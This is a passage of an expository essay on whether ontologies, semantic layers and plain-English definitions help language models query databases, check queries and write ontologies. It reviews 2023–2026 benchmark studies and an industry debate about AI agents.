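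All these tests measure what language models produce, but Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, looked inside two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. While the model was completing the sentence "Amsterdam is an instance of", they replaced part of its internal activity with the activity that "Australia" had produced. If the model stored an entity's class separately from other facts, this should change the answer from "city" to "country", but the model should still answer "Netherlands" when completing a sentence about which country Amsterdam belongs to. Zhang and colleagues could often change the class, but not without disturbing some of the other facts.

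Someone can reclassify Amsterdam in an ontology by editing one line, and can see which other statements depend on that line. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model. Better methods might separate one category more cleanly from the rest of what the model has learned, but for now people have to correct a category through the prompt, further training or a separate program.

### Questions about company databases

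Companies want their staff to be able to ask a database questions in English. A language model can translate these questions into SQL, the standard query language for databases, but it can't tell from a column name such as "amount" what the company means by a loss.

In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested whether an ontology helps GPT-4 answer questions about a database. All three worked for data.world, a vendor of knowledge graph software. The test had 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 tables. In one condition, GPT-4 received the table definitions and wrote SQL. In the other, it received an OWL ontology of insurance and wrote SPARQL, the query language for RDF data. Its accuracy was 16.7% with SQL and 54.2% with the ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with SQL and over a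 third right with the ontology.

The difference was large, but formal axioms may not have caused it. People had already written rules connecting the ontology to the tables, so GPT-4 did not have to work out those connections. The SQL prompt also contained no explanation of the business in any form.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave language models such an explanation in plain English, in a document of about 9,000 characters written by an analyst. The document is a simpler version of a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping between the terms people use, such as "revenue", and the tables where the data is stored. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. With the document, accuracy on 99 questions about a retailer rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from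 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4.

The document prevented mistakes that general knowledge could not. For example, one table recorded how much stock each store held on each day. Without the document, the language models often added up the daily figures and got totals about a thousand times too high. Because Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depended on such conventions, the size of the improvement partly reflects their choice of questions. Still, the document had no axioms, so at least some of the benefit attributed to ontologies comes simply from writing down what the terms mean.

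A semantic layer can also be a program that the language model has to use to query the data. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested one that their employer, dbt Labs, sells. The language model only chooses what to measure and how to break it down, such as total losses by policy, and the layer writes the SQL. They ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each. The layer could express eight of them. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, the other three required combinations of tables that the layer could not express.

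| Questions and method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight covered questions, SQL | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Eight covered questions, semantic layer | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Three uncovered questions, SQL | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Three uncovered questions, semantic layer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The layer could not express the three uncovered questions, just as the program could not describe the clinic's pharmacist until somebody added a class. TextQL, another vendor, concludes from the zeros that a better language model cannot help when the layer has no way to express the question. To fix this, Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model for the smallest addition that would cover all 11 questions, and it wrote three new tables with definitions. Accuracy through the layer then rose to 98.2% for Sonnet and 100% for Codex, compared with 90.0%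 and 84.1% for SQL written over the same new tables. So a language model could extend the vocabulary, but only after people had told it which questions it did not cover.

Ganz and Perigaud care more about how the two methods fail. A wrong SQL query usually returns a plausible number, while a question outside the layer produces an error message. The layer rules out mistakes in how the tables are combined, but a language model can still choose the wrong measure, so their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong.

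Hand-written definitions may not be necessary for this benchmark. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026), the vendor Bodo reports that its system answered the same 11 questions correctly in all 220 attempts without anyone modelling the data by hand. Competing products now score close to 100% on these published questions, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

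Some rules need enforcement even if the language model has read them. In *GROUND* (2026), language models that had a company's definitions in the prompt calculated its measures correctly every time, but on 35% to 47% of the questions they broke the rules about which rows of data a user may see. A program that enforced the rules removed these violations. The program could not make the models reliably notice when a measure had no definition or when they should ask what the user meant, because those steps depend on judgement.

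Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, researchers in Krakow from outside the industry, tested seven newer language models on UniProt, a public database of proteins, in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with no ontology in its prompt and 95.2% with UniProt's own ontology. The much weaker Gemma-4-31B improved from 15.7% to 44.4% with the ontology. On a private graph of nearly a billion facts, Sonnet got every question right without an ontology. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, it could send several queries and use the results to find out how the data was organized.

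When Orzechowski and colleagues replaced the names in Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, with meaningless codes, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 68.3%. Language models seem to depend on readable labels, much as a person understands "Chair" more easily than the code F_002.

These high scores were for questions a program generated from templates. On 170 human-written questions about UniProt, Sonnet's answers matched the expected ones only 11.8% of the time. The scoring was strict and the questions may have been harder in other ways, but working out what someone wants to know may well be more difficult than navigating the database.

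Language models can also use an ontology's English definitions, which reasoning programs ignore. *OA-RAG* (2026) moved some of an ontology's axioms into the English definitions of its terms. A reasoning program could then no longer answer the test questions, but a system that also read the definitions had all the information it needed. The English passages in Gruber's Ontolingua were only for people. Now a program can act on such passages too, although, like people, it may misread them.

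An ontology is most useful where the language model's own knowledge is wrong. In *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the right analysis tools with or without an ontology, but without one it misinterpreted measurements of air flow, calling both smooth flow and flow that had separated from a surface "turbulent". An ontology that listed the range of values for each kind of flow corrected nearly all these errors.

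### Ontologies as checkers

An ontology can also be used to check a query after a language model has written it. Allemang and Sequeda built such a check at data.world and described it in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024). Suppose the ontology states that policies are sold by agents, and GPT-4 writes a query for agents that are sold by policies. The check detects the reversed relation and sends GPT-4 a sentence explaining the error. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system returns "unknown". On the 2023 insurance questions, this raised accuracy from 54% to 72%, with another 8% of answers "unknown".

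That result combines the check with up to three more attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. It also doesn't include how often the check rejected a correct query. Orzechowski and colleagues designed their study to measure this. They compared three kinds of ontology for UniProt:

- The curated ontology is the one UniProt's publishers wrote, exactly as they released it.
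- The data-derived ontology is an automatic summary of which classes and relations occur together in the data at least five times.
- The model-written ontologies came from Claude Opus 5.5, which worked from the same summary and some sample entries. For the main comparison, the researchers replaced UniProt's names with codes so that Claude could not simply recall the published ontology.

Seven language models answered 210 questions three times each. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 included a query that the checks could examine, and about one in six of those was wrong. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors each check caught and its false alarms. They also inserted errors into correct queries, producing 9,753 faulty queries whose answers had changed. They registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before running any of the test questions.

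| Check on the language models' answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Model-written ontologies (coded names) | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| The answering language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Flags placed at random | – | – | 15.5% |

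The curated ontology flagged roughly 580 answers, of which about 100 were wrong. Flagging the same number at random would have found about 90 wrong answers, so the difference is small enough to be chance. With the other two kinds of ontology, a larger share of the flagged answers were wrong, but more than nine in ten wrong answers were missed.

Two annotators examined false alarms from the curated ontology and traced most of them to one of two causes. Either a query used a term that appeared in the data but not in the ontology, or the check treated missing information as an error. Neither is a mistake under OWL's open-world assumption. But some of the ontology's statements were wrong about the data. For example, it declared that one property had decimal values when all 139 values were whole numbers.

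In most of the missed errors that the annotators examined, the query followed a wrong path through the data or applied a wrong filter. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks who founded Dublin and gets a list of people born there. Every class and relation in the query fits the ontology, but the query answers a different question. When the researchers inserted errors of this kind, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum, the curated, data-derived and coded-name ontologies caught none of them. A language model given both the question and the query caught all 41 that it judged. An ontology alone is therefore enough to check whether a query makes sense, but not whether it matches what the user meant.

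False alarms from the curated ontology did surprisingly little harm. The language model could revise each flagged answer once, which fixed 28 wrong answers and spoiled 5 correct ones. When a language model acted as judge instead, revisions fixed 40 answers but spoiled 83, perhaps because the judge's reasons for doubting correct answers were more persuasive. Telling the model which rule it had broken worked no better overall than asking it to check again. A useful comparison would be how many errors the model fixes when asked to recheck answers chosen at random.

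Orzechowski and colleagues also ran the eight rules from Allemang and Sequeda's paper, which flagged 88% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. But two of the rules flag answers that contain identifiers instead of readable labels, and the UniProt questions called for identifiers. The other six rules flagged 35% of wrong answers and 22% of correct ones, somewhat better than random. GPT-4 also got nearly half the insurance questions wrong, which helps explain the rules' earlier success, because a flag is much more likely to be right when so many answers are wrong.

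The study cannot show that curated ontologies make worse checkers in general, because its registered comparisons cover only one database and questions from seven templates. On the questions written by people, where Sonnet made many more mistakes, the curated check beat random flags for UniProt but not for Rhea. The inserted errors also favoured the data-derived ontology, because the researchers used its summary of the data to generate many of them. A check based on such a summary will also rarely flag anything in that data, even when the data is wrong.

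UniProt's publishers also may not have designed its ontology for checking answers. Adding the missing terms and correcting the contradictions might make it a much better checker, and Orzechowski and colleagues recommend that publishers test their ontologies against their data before each release. Improving an ontology could take more than tidying up names. On the private graph, after an expert spent three hours matching the ontology's terms to the ones in the data, the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flagged rose from 56–73% to 70–85%, depending on the language model.

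### Ontologies written by language models

If language models can write ontologies, the work of curating them by hand matters less. In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models follow an established method for human ontologists. The language model first states what the ontology is for and lists questions the ontology should be able to answer. It then chooses classes and relations, looks for parts of existing ontologies to reuse, writes the axioms, and adds individuals and documentation. Other programs check the syntax, look for contradictions and flag common design mistakes, and the language model helps fix the problems they find.

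An earlier version of the system was tested only on wine, using GPT-3.5. The standard wine ontology is a popular teaching example, so it was probably in the model's training data. The new version covers wine, cheminformatics, environmental microbiology and sewer networks, and uses GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama-4 and DeepSeek. Fathallah and colleagues compared the results with expert-written ontologies. They counted classes, relations and axioms, compared names, and used a neural network to measure how similar phrases were in meaning. Most scores for similarity of meaning were between 0.5 and 0.8, where identical phrases would score 1.

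Similarity of this kind shows that a language model has found roughly the right topics, but not whether its ontology permits the right situations, which is what Guarino meant by coverage and precision. An ontology for the clinic could use the same names as an expert's and differ only in whether a patient may also be a clinician. It would score very highly, even though the sick doctor would contradict one ontology and not the other. An ontology that divides the clinic's work into episodes of care might be better than the expert's but get a lower score. Two experts working separately would also produce different ontologies, so the scores would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how similar experts' ontologies are to each other.

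Names that match can mislead language models too. Rovai gave Qwen3-Coder-30B 12 classes from the British defence standard and asked for the best match to each in another ontology. The model got six right, and a version with extra training on the standard got seven. When Rovai asked for the BFO counterpart of the standard's class "Entity", both chose BFO's "entity" and not "history", the match that the reasoning program had accepted. Rovai concluded that a language model is good at suggesting matches but poor at judging them. That may be true only of weaker models, since a closely related version of Qwen3-Coder was by far the worst of the seven in the UniProt study, answering 1.6% of the questions correctly without an ontology.

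Using an ontology tests it better than comparing it with a published one. In the UniProt study, Claude wrote ontologies from coded names for less than a dollar each. They had little in common with the curated ontology, with only about 21% overlap in their statements about which classes a relation can connect. Yet they raised far fewer false alarms than the curated ontology did, so ranking them by similarity to it would have given the wrong order for this use.

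Results in this test also varied widely. Of the three ontologies Claude wrote from the version of the summary with readable names, two flagged 3% and 7% of the correct answers, and the third flagged 24%. In the coded-name versions, Claude added between 73 and 759 axioms stating that two classes share no members, but none of these axioms produced an additional flag. Ontologies by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged about 60% of correct queries, compared with 10% for Claude's. One good ontology from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and users should test each one on real queries.

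Researchers have found it hard to compare such systems. Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón (2025), in *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering*, reviewed 30 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found no common tasks, datasets or measures. Some papers did not release enough code or detail to repeat the work. Most used the language model as an assistant to human ontologists. *OntoURL* (2025), an attempt at a common benchmark, found that language models were good at understanding existing ontologies but had trouble reasoning with them and learning new ones. Language models have become much better at formal reasoning since then, so that finding may no longer hold. Even a language model that reasons perfectly would need information about which situations the clinic wants to allow, and people who share an ontology may have to agree on those situations first.

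### The 2026 argument over AI agents

In 2026, many companies were building AI agents that look up data and act on it, and people in the industry argued about whether these agents need ontologies. In *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*, Jessica Talisman (2026) argued that they do. Talisman wrote that semantic layers had solved a real problem, since different teams in a company used to calculate "revenue" differently. But a formula for revenue does not explain why revenue fell in the third quarter or which customers might leave. Talisman argued that this requires an ontology that describes customers, orders, products and markets and how they are related, so that the system can infer facts nobody entered. The article's main examples of success were the Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT and the software company Palantir.

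An ontology alone doesn't explain a fall in revenue either, because someone has to supply the data and a theory of what makes customers buy. Talisman also says that SNOMED CT enables programs to recognize "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing. Any current language model can do this without SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT is still useful here because it lets every hospital record the same code, and a language model that understands both terms doesn't guarantee that hospitals will do so.

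The opposite view appeared two weeks later in *Why LLMs Don't Need Ontologies (But Knowledge Graphs Do)* (VP(WP), 2026). Its author, who signs as VP(WP), points out that ChatGPT can give someone a good pasta recipe without consulting an ontology, because it learned how people classify food from text whose writers took those classifications for granted. But VP(WP) thinks the systems people build around a language model often need an ontology, especially if they store facts for others to query, combine several sources or have to explain their conclusions. VP(WP) advises starting with a simple schema and adding axioms only when a task requires them.

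Talisman and VP(WP) disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend explicit categories for data that many people share, and neither claims that a language model needs them to hold a conversation. They differ mainly on how much formal modelling a typical company should pay for. The evidence so far supports VP(WP)'s caution, because a short English document produced large improvements and the strongest language model in the UniProt study gained almost nothing from the published ontology. But those studies measured whether language models answered questions correctly, not whether separate organizations could combine their records, which is the main purpose of the ontologies Talisman admires.

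Vendors use the word "ontology" loosely, which makes the argument harder to follow. Ganz and Perigaud call dbt's semantic layer a "structured ontology", although Talisman argues that a semantic layer is not an ontology. Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer for figures that go to a board or an auditor, and letting the language model write its own SQL when someone is exploring the data. This is sensible whatever the layer is called, because mistakes in figures for a board or an auditor do much more harm, and people exploring data are much more likely to ask unforeseen questions.

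*Your Data Agent Needs One Definition of Revenue* (tianpan.co, 2026) says that a shared definition turns "revenue" from a token that the language model interprets into "a symbol the model references". This describes the benefit well, since the definition guarantees that everybody who asks for revenue gets the same figure, but it leaves out the step of interpreting the request. When a manager asks how much the company made last month, the language model has to decide whether that means revenue, profit or cash received. That is a question like the receptionist's, and the definition doesn't answer it for the language model.

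Some systems try to learn from such cases. *AgentOnto* (2026) describes an agent for company data that uses an ontology to plan its analysis and updates the ontology when it receives confirmed feedback. If the manager explains that "made" meant profit, the agent could use that meaning for later requests. The company would then have to decide whether to adopt the manager's definition for all users.
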